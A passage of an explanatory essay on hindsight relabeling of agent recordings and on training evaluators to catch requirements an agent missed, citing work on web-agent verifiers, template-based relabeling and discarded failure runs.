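The supplier agent's relabeled request differs from the original mainly by omitting the price cap, which the agent missed. A buyer who asked for a comparison might also have a budget, a deadline or a minimum quality in mind. But because a relabeler writes the request to fit what the agent did, it may mention only the requirements the agent met. An evaluator trained on such pairs would see successes in which the agent met every requirement, but would get little practice finding a requirement the agent neglected.

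This too is an inference, but Rosset and colleagues found something similar while developing a verifier for web agents. When a model wrote the success criteria and applied them in the same call, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They now have the model write the criteria from the task alone. They don't report how much this change helped by itself, but they attribute roughly half of their total improvement in agreement with people to better criteria.

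Li and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using templates. The template "Put a hot [object] in [receptacle]" requires the agent to heat the object and put it away, and the relabeler can't drop either part without choosing a different template. Easy goals still dominated the relabeled data. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the data, and the agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded at that task only about 55% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may not have a fixed list of goals, and that an unintended goal may be useless to the user or even malicious. They suggest scoring each new goal against the user's instruction and filtering out harmful ones.

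Relabeled negatives have the opposite problem, because a model that writes a near-miss instruction adds a requirement that the recording violates, whether or not a user would ask for it. Instructions taken from other recordings avoid this problem.

A developer who has genuine failures can avoid both problems by keeping the original request. The supplier run fails the request with the price cap but satisfies the request for a comparison. Training on both pairs forces the evaluator to consider the instruction, as relabeled negatives do, but the failure is genuine and the requirement the agent missed came from a user. Neither Li and colleagues nor *Learning from Hindsight* trained an evaluator this way, so the benefit is untested.

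Such pairs would still leave out many failures, because relabelers discard runs they can't use. *Learning from Hindsight* discards a recording if the gripper never clearly touches anything, which removes many missed grasps. Developers can also drop runs with serious errors or give them less weight. Both filters make sense for training an agent, which should not copy such runs. But an evaluator needs these runs, labeled as failures under their original instructions, so a developer who reuses an agent's relabeled dataset would have to recover them from the discarded recordings.
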